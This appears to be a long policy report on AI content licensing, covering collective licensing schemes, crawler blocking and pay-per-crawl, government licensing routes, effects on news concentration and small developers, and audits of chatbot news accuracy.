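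A fee that rises with revenue is easy on new companies, RSL co-founder Doug Leeds told Guaglione (2026) in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. The advances that record labels demanded from streaming services had the opposite effect. But in an earlier Digiday report, *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content*, Leeds expected the fee to include minimum thresholds, which would reduce the advantage to new companies if they were high.

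Yahoo is an unusual first customer because it was already a member of the collective at its launch in 2025 and, as a publisher, stands to receive money from the system as well as pay into it. Its signature is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI or Google will sign. ASCAP could rely on a Supreme Court ruling when it sued stations, and it held the rights to nearly all the popular music they played. The ILC has no comparable ruling in its favour, and a developer that believes retrieval or training is fair use can go without the licence.

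Mather Economics, an analytics firm, estimated on the day of the launch that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, a larger share than the one over which radio networks boycotted ASCAP. It based the estimate on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and on research into how models improve with more data. This method estimates what the data contributes, not what a buyer with free alternatives will pay.

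Collectives can also fail their own members, as complaints about ASCAP's payments to a small circle of writers suggest. A critic published by Infojustice argues that such bodies often fail to deliver the savings they promise. The ILC's members can leave whenever they like, which gives them some protection that ASCAP's early members lacked.

In mid-2024 the Copyright Clearance Center, an older collective, took a narrower approach by adding AI rights to the annual licence that companies already bought for photocopying and email. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), these rights cover use inside the subscribing company, such as feeding journal articles to an internal AI system. The Center already had the customers and the billing system, and its licensees did not need to be chatbot developers.

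### Licence terms that a bot can read

Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to list which automated visitors, or crawlers, may read which pages. The file can only allow or refuse access. The RSL standard adds terms, so a site can admit a crawler on condition that the crawler's owner credits the source, pays for each page fetched, or pays each time a page helps produce an answer. PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab's CoMP spec forces LLMs to pay before they crawl* describes a similar specification from the advertising industry's technical body.

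A publisher's earnings can differ greatly depending on whether developers pay per page or per answer. If a developer pays one cent to fetch an article and keeps a copy, the publisher earns one cent even if the developer uses the article in 5,000 answers. At a tenth of a cent per answer, the publisher would earn $5.

Digiday pointed out that neither standard had any real enforcement, and AI companies were not yet complying with RSL's. Pay-per-crawl adds a way to enforce payment, because Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which carry web traffic for millions of sites, can identify crawlers and block those that haven't paid. A crawler that passes itself off as a person's browser may still get through. Creative Commons, which promotes free sharing, cautiously supports these systems but worries that they could make knowledge harder to reach. Fees aimed at AI companies can also fall on researchers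 and archives.

Most public evidence of payment comes from contracts, and very little from tolls. Microsoft agreed to pay the magazine publisher People Inc. by use, and People Inc. said that blocking non-paying bots had "brought almost everyone to the table," according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft deal signals pay-per-use path for AI access to People Inc. content*. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that Google has been expanding a scheme that pays by the value of the content. Blocking therefore seems to work as a threat that gets large companies to make private deals.

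The threat to block crawlers is weakest against Google, because a publisher that blocks Google's search crawler also disappears from its search results. Britain's competition authority has ordered Google to build an opt-out. Some publishers are also trying contract law. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes website terms that permit copying only for search and under which publishers would bill, then sue, anyone who copies more. A contract claim would avoid the fair use question, but the publisher would have to show that the crawler's owner had accepted the terms, perhaps without anyone having read them.

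### Three routes through government

| Route | Can an owner refuse? | Must a developer pay? | Who sets the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | No | Yes | A public body or a formula |
| Opt-out exception | Yes, by opting out in advance | Only for works whose owners opted out | The two sides |
| Bargaining code | Usually | Yes, if the code covers it | The two sides, or an arbitrator if they fail |

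In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, with no right for owners to opt out. A government-appointed body would set a royalty as a share of revenue, and a single non-profit would collect and distribute it. The proposal went out for comment and would require amending the copyright act. Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, dissented and asked for an exception that would let developers train without paying.

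The argument for statutory licensing is that it reaches owners and developers whom private deals leave out. Under a statutory licence, Ross Intelligence, which Thomson Reuters refused to license, could have paid and continued operating. Most owners object because they could not refuse a licence. News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025) calls statutory licences "generally disfavored." The two-cent royalty on piano rolls also shows how long a price can stay unchanged once legislators have set it.

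Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), a proposal from a European think tank, is meant to soften that objection. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into one fund, and owners could no longer opt their public pages out of training. The scheme would not cover paywalled material or retrieval, so publishers could keep selling licences for both. Part of the money would go to libraries, archives and public broadcasters, and authors would be guaranteed a share of the rest.

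That guarantee addresses a real problem. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports the paper's argument that training fees go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or label, and may never reach the author. The payments could still be small. At a 3% rate, a company with €1 billion of EU revenue would pay €30 million. If two-thirds of that went to a million people, they would get an average of €20 each before costs.

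The EU already has a copyright exception that lets owners opt out, and its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs. The case for the exception is that developers can use most of the web without negotiating, while owners can still refuse or charge. Owners reply that they have to do the work of opting out, and that doing so doesn't affect models already trained. Nicola Lucchi's 2025 study for the European Parliament found a mismatch between the exception and the way developers train generative models, and recommended harmonised opt-outs, more disclosure and fair licensing.

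In March 2026, the European Parliament adopted a resolution that found the existing rules insufficient and asked for measures to help voluntary licensing. The European Commission (2026) welcomed this in its reply. The Commission opened a consultation on 13 May and may propose legislation in 2027, according to OPI's *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform of European Copyright*.

In December 2024 the British government said it preferred a copyright exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's. Of those who answered its online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% backed the government's choice. Respondents chose to take part and many worked in creative industries, so the results don't represent public opinion, but they showed the political opposition to the plan. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to drop the idea and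 build on licensing. Later that month the government said it no longer had a preferred option. That leaves the existing law in place, and the Getty case showed that it does little to help a copyright owner who cannot prove that the training happened in Britain.

Australia ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. Its attorney general, Michelle Rowland, asked an advisory group of copyright owners, technology companies and others to consider a paid collective licence under the Copyright Act or a voluntary system. She also asked the group to consider a cheaper way to bring small claims.

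Nobody has yet applied a bargaining code to AI training. Such a code would follow the Australian and Canadian news laws, with arbitration if talks fail. It suits publishers better than a compulsory licence because it lets them negotiate, but it offers little to authors who don't want to license at any price. A developer could avoid a charge on retrieval by dropping the country's news, as Meta did in Canada, but would find a charge on past training harder to avoid.

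Developers who believe that training is lawful without payment object to all three routes. ITIF's *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026), from an American technology think tank, argues for treating the copying used to train a model separately from the model's output. On that view, the law should intervene when an answer reproduces somebody's work, but learning from the work does not harm its owner. The argument is much weaker for retrieval, where the system copies a particular article to answer a particular question.

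Another objection is that licensing would move AI development to countries that let developers train for free. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright Licensing and Human Advancement* (2024) answers that collective licences did not stop recorded music, broadcasting, cable or photocopying. The history supports this, although the fee on internet radio protected older stations from new competitors. A charge on sales, like the one Open Future proposes, would also remove the reason to move training abroad, because a company would owe the same in Europe wherever it had trained its model.

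## What the AI deals have done to access and concentration

An AI licensing deal may help a large publisher pull ahead of smaller ones by bringing it money and readers. It may also protect a large AI developer from competition if smaller developers can't afford the same licence. Researchers have collected far more data on publishers than on developers.

### Which outlets AI systems cite

In *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, Carragher (2026) and Kathleen Carley, both at Carnegie Mellon University, make the widest comparison so far. They used Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata to identify the owners of 9,761 news outlets, and traffic estimates to calculate the HHI of online news in 77 countries. They then looked at citations, the sources that AI systems link to in their answers. Their main data are answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Google's AI Overviews (the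 summaries above its search results) to questions that people often ask Google.

Carragher and Carley found that ChatGPT's citations were more concentrated among outlets than visits were, with a median HHI ratio of 1.35. For example, if four outlets in a country receive 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of visits, the HHI of those visits is 3,000. If an AI system gives the same outlets 55%, 30%, 10% and 5% of its citations, the HHI of those citations is 4,050, or 1.35 times as high. The median ratios for the other systems ranged from 1.23 for Grok to 2.08 for Gemini. When outlets were grouped by owner, the ratios ranged from 1.11 to 1.79.

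Popularity alone does not determine which outlets AI systems cite most. The most-cited outlet was also the most-visited in only 21 of 76 countries, and the systems' rankings of outlets were more similar to one another than to the ranking by visits.

Carragher and Carley also estimated that ownership concentration in American online news would rise by 33% if all Google searches went through AI Overviews and readers followed the citations. The October 2026 merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery, which put CBS News and CNN under one owner, raised it by 10%. Nobody has yet shown that readers do follow the citations, so the 33% figure is a scenario, not a forecast.

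Some of the extra concentration may be unavoidable, since an AI answer names a few sources while a country's readers spread their visits over many sites. The questions were also mostly in English and weighted towards the United States. More importantly, Carragher and Carley did not compare licensed outlets with unlicensed ones, so their results cannot show that the deals caused any of the concentration. One comparison suggests that other causes matter more. In March 2026 OpenAI had 17 times as many publisher partnerships as Google, according to BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, yet Google's Gemini had the most concentrated citations and ChatGPT's were among the least concentrated. The systems differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

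### Does a deal bring more citations?

For their *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), OtterlyAI and PressRanger matched 129 million AI citations from June 2026 with 91 deals between AI companies and news publishers. Among the news pages that ChatGPT cited at least once, those from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers with no deal.

OpenAI mostly signed large, well-known, English-language publishers, which ChatGPT might have cited often anyway. Microsoft's Copilot provides some evidence of this. It gave 61% to 85% more citations per page to publishers that had signed with OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity, although none of those deals was with Microsoft.

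A better test uses publishers that signed only with OpenAI. ChatGPT cited their pages 112% more than unlicensed pages, but the other platforms, where an OpenAI deal should make no difference, also cited them 45% more. If the 45% measures how prominent these publishers already were, the remaining advantage on ChatGPT is about 46% (2.12 ÷ 1.45 = 1.46). That advantage may not mean that OpenAI favours its partners, because a deal can give ChatGPT articles that a paywall or a crawler block would otherwise keep out. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no comparable advantage on those companies' own systems.

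OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe the result as an association, not proof of cause. Both sell related services. OtterlyAI monitors how often AI systems mention a brand, and PressRanger distributes press releases. They have not published how they chose the comparable unlicensed publishers, according to *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

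A few media groups get most of any advantage from the deals. Five groups received 69% of all citations to licensed publishers, and 89% went to English-language publications. About 59% of the citations to licensed publishers went to lists of the best products, buying guides and reviews, and only 5% went to dated news articles. A deal may therefore help a publisher's shopping advice much more than its news reporting.

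### Fewer clicks for everybody

A citation sends a publisher a reader only if somebody clicks on it. TollBit, which sells publishers tools for detecting and charging AI crawlers, measures how often people do. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* reports these click-through rates for 2025, to which the table adds the number of visits that a million links would produce:

| Publishers | Start of comparison | Fourth quarter | Visits per million links |
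|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI deal | 8.8% (first quarter) | 1.33% | 88,000, falling to 13,300 |
| Without a deal | 0.8% (second quarter) | 0.27% | 8,000, falling to 2,700 |

Courtney Radsch co-wrote a report on the licensing market for the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly think tank. In her Brookings commentary she writes that this "deal premium" had essentially evaporated by the end of 2025. That is right about the number of readers, since the gap in click-through rates shrank from about eight percentage points to one. At 5 cents a visit, licensed publishers' advantage on a million links fell from about $4,000 to about $530. But their click-through rate was still about five times as high as that of other publishers.

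Buttle (2025), in *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate*, warned that OpenAI's choice of partners could decide which publishers succeed. He attributed the partners' higher clickthrough rate partly to the large boxes in which ChatGPT displayed their articles. He also pointed out that a search engine's ranking may be opaque but generally applies to every site, whereas an AI company can sign a deal with one publisher and not another without having to give a reason. A new publication might need a deal to grow but be too small to get one.

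For now the deals have little effect on readership because AI tools send publishers so few readers. TollBit found that these tools accounted for about 0.12% of the visits that publishers received through links on other sites, compared with about 80% for Google. Deals could matter much more if chatbots replaced ordinary search. They have not protected the publishers that signed them from the decline in clicks, since readers can now get answers from a summary without visiting the site.

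### Who gets paid

Money from AI deals has reached few publishers. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) lists local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and Indigenous media, publishers in languages other than English, and many specialist titles as largely absent from the market. Most publishers with deals have famous brands and enough lawyers that AI companies find it worthwhile to settle with them.

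AI systems still use the work of publishers without licensing deals. In a sample of 16 American industries, OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that trade and niche publications received 76% of news citations, and that about five-sixths of those went to publishers with no deal. These publishers can ask crawlers to stay away, but by TollBit's count, 30% of AI scraping in late 2025 ignored such requests.

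Even the best-paid publishers could not fund their newsrooms from these fees alone. The New York Times spends close to $2 billion a year on journalism, according to PPC Land's *New York Times journalism costs $2bn a year*, and its deal with Amazon covers little more than 1% of that. But the money can still give a publisher a big advantage over a competitor, since $20 million a year would pay for about 130 journalists at $150,000 each.

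The company that holds the material often keeps the money. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public deals for news, images, academic work and users' posts. Only 16 had a disclosed price, totalling $677 million, and only six shared revenue with the people who created the material. Reddit, for example, had sold $203 million of data licences by early 2024 and paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

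These payments could make news ownership more concentrated over time by helping large groups outlast or buy smaller ones, but nobody has yet shown that this has happened. Local papers were closing and merging long before 2023, so a rising HHI alone would not prove that the deals were responsible.

### What a licence costs a small developer

OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp roughly $50 million a year for its articles. A licence at that price would cost 0.5% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year, and five times annual revenue for one that earns $10 million.

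A publisher has good reason to accept less than that price, because supplying another customer costs it very little and it gains from any fee that exceeds the cost of making the deal. If it charged both firms 0.5% of revenue, the small one would pay $50,000. The cost of negotiating can still shut out small developers, as it does small newspapers. If a deal costs the publisher $5,000 to arrange, it gains nothing from a start-up with revenue of $1 million, which would pay $5,000.

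The economist Christian Peukert argues in *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025) that fixed costs will concentrate the market, because only a few firms can afford to negotiate, audit and integrate large content deals. He predicts a "dual consolidation," with a few big publishers selling to a few big developers. Buying an archive once would not solve a small developer's problem, he argues, because data goes out of date. In an experiment he and his colleagues ran, personalised news recommendations lost all their benefit after a day and a half without fresh data on what a reader had clicked. The experiment concerned clicks rather than articles, so it is only an analogy, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news clearly needs new articles.

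Peukert wants a statutory or collective licence open to every developer on the same terms, and the law professor Kristelia García also favours compulsory licences. Peukert discloses that he belongs to two German collecting societies, which might gain from such a system.

There is little evidence that licence fees have stopped a small developer. The clearest case of one being stopped is Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up, but Thomson Reuters had refused to sell it a licence at any price. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub told the US Copyright Office that a duty to get consent would leave AI to "a small set of companies," as quoted by The Scholarly Kitchen. Microsoft would surely be one of those companies, so the warning is not simply self-serving. But Microsoft was also defending lawsuits over training and would save money if it needed no licences.

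The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement probably deters some people, though mostly from using pirated books. At its rate of roughly $3,100 a book, a start-up that had downloaded 10,000 of them would owe about $31 million. The lawful method in that case, buying printed books and scanning them, also favours large firms. At a hypothetical $15 a book, buying and scanning as many books as the settlement covered would cost about $7 million. Anthropic could easily pay that, but it is most of a year's revenue for a firm that brings in $10 million.

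Universities and developers that let anyone download their models may earn nothing from them. A licence priced as a share of revenue would therefore cost them little, but a flat fee could be more than they can afford. Payment per answer doesn't suit a downloadable model, because its maker cannot count the answers it gives on other people's computers. European law gives universities a copyright exception for scientific research that copyright owners cannot opt out of, but commercial start-ups don't qualify.

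### Paying for something that may be free

Large developers argue in court that they need no permission to train on published work, but they also buy licences. Lemley and Noti-Victor (2025), in *Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Content Licensing*, suggest that this may be a way to raise rivals' costs. When a large developer pays for a licence it may not need, it helps create a licensing market, and under the Texaco ruling the existence of such a market can count against fair use. If the fair use defence then fails, every developer has to pay, and the large ones can best afford it.

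OpenAI is spending heavily to establish that training is fair use, and a ruling in its favour would protect its competitors too. Aeolian, by contrast, held exclusive rights to the songs in its test case over piano rolls and wanted the court to rule that it had to pay.

The wording of the deals also counts against a deliberate plan. The lawyer Michael Weinberg, who argued in 2024 that the deals might shut out new developers, thought AI companies' lawyers were trying to avoid creating evidence of a market for training rights. The public descriptions were about easier access to the material, not a right to train on it. A company that wanted to force its rivals to pay would say it was buying the right to train. Companies also have more ordinary reasons to sign, such as ending a lawsuit or getting a reliable supply of new articles.

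However, if courts do conclude from these contracts that a licensing market exists, small developers will face the same law whether or not anyone planned that outcome.

Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, replies that such a precedent would hardly matter to small developers, because owners have little incentive to sue a start-up with no money. That is persuasive about owners who only want to be paid, but Thomson Reuters had another motive, since Ross was competing with it. A start-up also becomes a more attractive target as it succeeds. At the statutory minimum of $750 a work, a company that had infringed 100,000 works would face a claim of $75 million. Investors would want to know about such a claim before putting money in, since Napster's investors were themselves sued.

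### How high is the barrier?

Most news deals seem to leave publishers free to sell to other developers. Every publisher that Microsoft had signed by July 2026 had also signed with at least one other AI company, according to OtterlyAI and PressRanger. The magazine publisher Condé Nast has deals with OpenAI and Amazon, and a representative said it was working on others with smaller AI companies, as Publishers Weekly's *As Industry Demands AI Licensing Frameworks, Emerging Tech Can Help* reports.

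If five developers would each pay a news group $50 million a year, one that wanted exclusive rights would have to offer more than $250 million, and its rivals could still buy similar articles from another newspaper. Exclusivity makes more sense for material with no close substitute, such as a specialised scientific archive.

Because most contracts are secret, nobody can rule out exclusive terms, and other terms, such as the early access and volume discounts Peukert mentions, can have a similar effect. Brookings notes that Google and Microsoft sell AI products that take readers from publishers while also building the systems through which publishers license their work. A small developer that bought articles through a competitor's marketplace would depend on that competitor for its supply.

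Computing is a much higher barrier than licensing for anyone trying to build a leading model from scratch. The largest developers spend billions of dollars a year on chips and data centres. For a company that spends $5 billion, one $50 million licence adds 1% to the bill and ten add 10%. Licensing matters more for firms like Ross, which build a product for one profession. Their computing may cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the price of the content, or a refusal to sell it, can determine whether they have a viable business.

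Copying without a licence also costs money. TollBit (2026) says that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages, and estimates that supplying a consumer AI product this way costs tens of millions of dollars a year. TollBit sells the licensed alternative, so it benefits from a high estimate. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a small developer might save money with a cheap licence.

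Barnett (2026) thinks that large AI platforms face real competition from one another and from specialised developers, and that competition authorities have little basis yet to intervene. He sees a better case for enforcing copyright more firmly, so that expensive creative work can still attract finance. The two positions are consistent only if enforcement doesn't drive out the specialised developers.

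The difference in access between large and small developers depends on what courts require permission for. If training is fair use, a small developer can collect most of the same text as OpenAI without signing anything, and mainly lacks the licensed feeds of new or paywalled articles. If training needs permission, no developer can get it for everything, as Sag argues in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (2025), and a large firm is better able to survive the lawsuits. Fagan (2026) proposes a middle course, in which developers could use a standard, non-exclusive licence where owners are likely to withdraw valuable material and bargaining fails. Fair use would otherwise stay as it is.

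The Scholarly Kitchen points out that licensing did not stop earlier technologies. But a technology can succeed while the number of firms selling it shrinks. Any roll maker or radio station could license songs, whereas streaming services had to reach a separate agreement with each major record company, and only a handful of services now have most of the subscribers.

The AI deals, like the streaming contracts, are private and negotiated one at a time. But no single news publisher can keep a new AI developer out of the market the way a major label could keep out a new music service, because a chatbot can answer most questions from other sources.

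## Whether the AI deals make answers more accurate or systems safer

A chatbot can find most facts in several places, which limits how much one publisher's licence can improve its answers. But companies on both sides have presented their deals as good for accuracy. In OpenAI's announcement of its deal with News Corp, the publisher's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said the agreement would set new standards "for veracity, for virtue and for value."

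Licensing could make AI systems safer in three ways. Access to reliable articles could make answers more accurate. Contract terms could prevent some misuse, such as imitating a singer's voice without consent. Copyright owners could also use their bargaining power to reduce wider hazards, such as AI helping people carry out cyberattacks. There is far more evidence on accuracy than on the other two.

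### Three audits of AI news answers

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. An ordinary Google search could find every article within its first three results. The Columbia Journalism Review published their report, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

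The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 30 questions about the news.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots for two weeks on multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC stories in six languages.

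| Audit | When tested | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJR | February 2025 | 1,600 | More than 60% wrong |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | 2,709 | 45% had a significant problem of some kind; 20% had a significant problem with accuracy |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | 12,600 | 12% wrong |

The tasks were too different for these figures to show a trend. Few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and multiple-choice questions make guessing easier. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%.

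### Did licensed publishers do better?

Of these three audits, only the Tow Center's looked at licensing, and its results were mixed. Time magazine, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, also had a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from National Geographic, which had no deal with the company and had disallowed its crawler. In an earlier Tow Center test, OpenAI's partners did better than other publishers only some of the time, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT search can't find the real news*.

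These examples show that a deal doesn't guarantee accuracy, but not that deals make no difference. Ten excerpts per publisher is a small sample. Even if ChatGPT could identify 30% of each publisher's excerpts on average, it would get one or none right for about one publisher in seven by chance. CJR also doesn't give separate averages for licensed and unlicensed publishers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that ChatGPT cited licensed pages more often, but a chatbot can cite a page often and still misreport it.

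A better test would compare how an AI system handles a publisher's articles before and after its developer signs a deal with that publisher, and do the same for a system whose developer did not sign. No later audit appears to have done this.

### What better access could fix

Suzgun and colleagues had AI models sort the chatbots' errors by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found no relevant information or too little of it. In another 33%, it had found a different source on the same subject, with different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. The chatbots used the English-language figure. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer.

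This supports the argument for licensing, because a deal can give a chatbot articles it could not otherwise reach. But these two kinds of error affected only about 8.5% of answers, so even perfect access to every publisher could not have raised the multiple-choice scores by more than that. A licence with one publisher would fix only some of these errors, since the chatbot would still have to pick the right article.

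One publisher may matter little to accuracy. On questions about the BBC's own stories, Claude answered 90% correctly without ever citing the BBC, and GPT-5 answered 85% correctly while citing it in 0.2% of answers. The BBC asks many AI crawlers not to access its site, so these systems probably found the same facts elsewhere.

Access probably matters most for stories that few outlets cover. Every chatbot was least accurate in Hindi, where the average was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Many of the Hindi errors concerned local events. Publishers in languages other than English have few licensing deals, so the deals mostly add articles in English, where the answers were already good.

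A contract could more easily improve how often a chatbot credits its sources. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked four AI models about 140 Canadian articles with web search switched on. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian outlet in the text. When asked for sources, the models named one in 74% to 97% of answers. No Canadian publisher had a licence comparable to the American and British ones, so the study did not test licensing. But it shows that a developer could name its sources much more often if a contract required it.

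### Have newer systems improved?

BBC journalists judged the same four assistants twice, about six months apart, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The improvement is probably real, because the first round used mostly paid versions and the second used free ones. But the share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy at all. The samples were fairly small, at 362 answers and then 237. The BBC wants more control over how AI companies use its reporting, which may have made its journalists stricter, though this would apply to both rounds.

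In an older test of questions about recent news, the best score rose from roughly 60% in 2022 to the low 80s by 2024. The best chatbot that Suzgun and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 95.6% on arguably harder questions. Licences probably don't explain much of this improvement, since Claude and GPT-5 did well on BBC stories while hardly ever citing the BBC.

Chatbots are much less reliable when the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. The accuracy of the four chatbots they tested this way fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. They wrote these questions to mislead, so ordinary users would probably see fewer errors. The test covered only four days of English-language news. GPT-5 did worst, and OpenAI has since released several newer models.

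Tests published in 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact also gave mixed results. In August Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims online, even after it had published articles about them. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions, but some presented outdated information as current.

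Some errors have more to do with how developers design chatbots than with what the chatbots can read. Licensing more articles does not train a chatbot to express doubt or decline to answer. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. In the EBU study, assistants refused only 0.5% of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round.

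### Does blocking leave chatbots with worse sources?

If reliable publishers keep AI crawlers out, chatbots may have to rely on unreliable sites, as Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) argued in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, written for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

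The most detailed evidence comes from *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026), which combines four years of traffic estimates for 8,082 news and media sites with ratings of their factual reliability. By December 2025, 3,224 of these sites had blocked at least one AI system. Because they included many of the largest and most reliable sites, the average quality of the sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity fell. The average quality of those open to Gemini stayed about the same.

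Readers who clicked a link in an AI answer reached more reliable sites, on average, than people using ordinary search. Highly reliable sites received between 61.5% and 70.9% of the visits from each AI system, compared with 55.3% of those from search engines. When a reliable site blocked Perplexity, most of the readers it lost went to other large, reliable sites that were still open to Perplexity. The links readers clicked may differ from the sources a chatbot used to write its answer. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, examined more than 366,000 citations in AI answers and found that they seldom pointed to low-credibility news sources.

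Blocking can still remove an important source. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, reports in *Revealed* that ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC at all in its test. Even if an answer is correct, that is a loss for readers who want to check it against an outlet they trust.

The strongest evidence against the fear of a collapse in quality comes from a test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard itself. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that they asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

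The counterclaim is therefore right about the supply of sources, but so far it has not reliably predicted how accurate the answers are. Licensing can also increase or reduce that supply. A deal opens a publisher's pages to one developer, but the hope of a deal gives other publishers a reason to block crawlers. A small publisher that blocks them and never gets an offer disappears from the answers.

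### Who can enforce the limits on misuse

Record companies and Disney limited AI products mainly for commercial reasons, but some of the limits also protect the public. For example, a fake song that stays on Udio is harder to pass off elsewhere as a real recording, though somebody could still record it as it plays.

Each contract covers only one company's product. Someone who cannot imitate a singer on Suno may be able to with another program, including one that runs on a home computer. Record companies had the same problem when the copying limits in digital tape recorders did not apply to computers. There was little time to test Disney's ban on using actors' faces and voices before OpenAI gave up Sora.

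Usually only the companies that signed a contract can sue over a breach. Universal could sue Udio, but a listener deceived by a fake song could not, and a singer outside the deal would have to rely on other laws that protect a person's name or voice. Outsiders may never learn whether anyone has enforced these terms, because a record company would normally complain in private first.

Promises to credit publishers are hard to enforce for a different reason, which is that publishers have to find the mistakes before they can complain about them. According to TechRadar, the Tow Center's earlier test found that ChatGPT often attributed quotations from Politico to the wrong person, about a year after OpenAI promised to credit articles from Politico's owner, Axel Springer. Brookings notes that publishers negotiating one-to-one deals cannot see how AI companies use their articles, or how often.

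Even a publisher that finds an error may have no claim against the AI company. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told the Tow Center that the magazine's AI partners intended to present its journalism accurately but had not committed to being right every time. That intention is much harder to enforce than a maximum error rate would be.

### Why wider safety is missing

News Corp's promise to share its expertise with OpenAI at least concerns the quality of answers, which the Biltmore Agreement on radio news did not address. But the announcement mentions no safety testing, no limits on what OpenAI's models can do, and no right for News Corp to inspect them. The Internet Licensing Collective can audit a licensee's records, but only to check how it has used members' work. The reported terms of the music and film deals limit particular products and do not cover hazards such as cyberattacks.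 Most contracts are secret, so one of them may contain a broader safety term, but copyright owners have little reason to ask for one.

Suppose an outside safety test would cost a developer $5 million and spare the public $100 million in harm. A publisher could demand the test as part of its licence, but the developer would then want to pay up to $5 million less for the articles. The publisher would lose that money, while almost all the benefit would go to people who are not part of the negotiation. The publisher therefore does better financially without the test, even though the test would prevent 20 times its cost in harm.

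Publishers have little power to insist on safer systems, because a developer can do without any one newspaper. Publishers also have no special knowledge of how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

A publisher could reasonably ask for regular tests of how accurately a chatbot reports its articles, because mistakes can damage the publisher's reputation. In a survey that the BBC published alongside the EBU study, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors. Testing for wider hazards needs someone concerned with public safety rather than the price of a licence. Full Fact reports that the head of Microsoft's AI division told the BBC there was now broad agreement that AI companies should submit to independent auditors. These auditors would have access to the companies' systems and report to regulators and outside experts.
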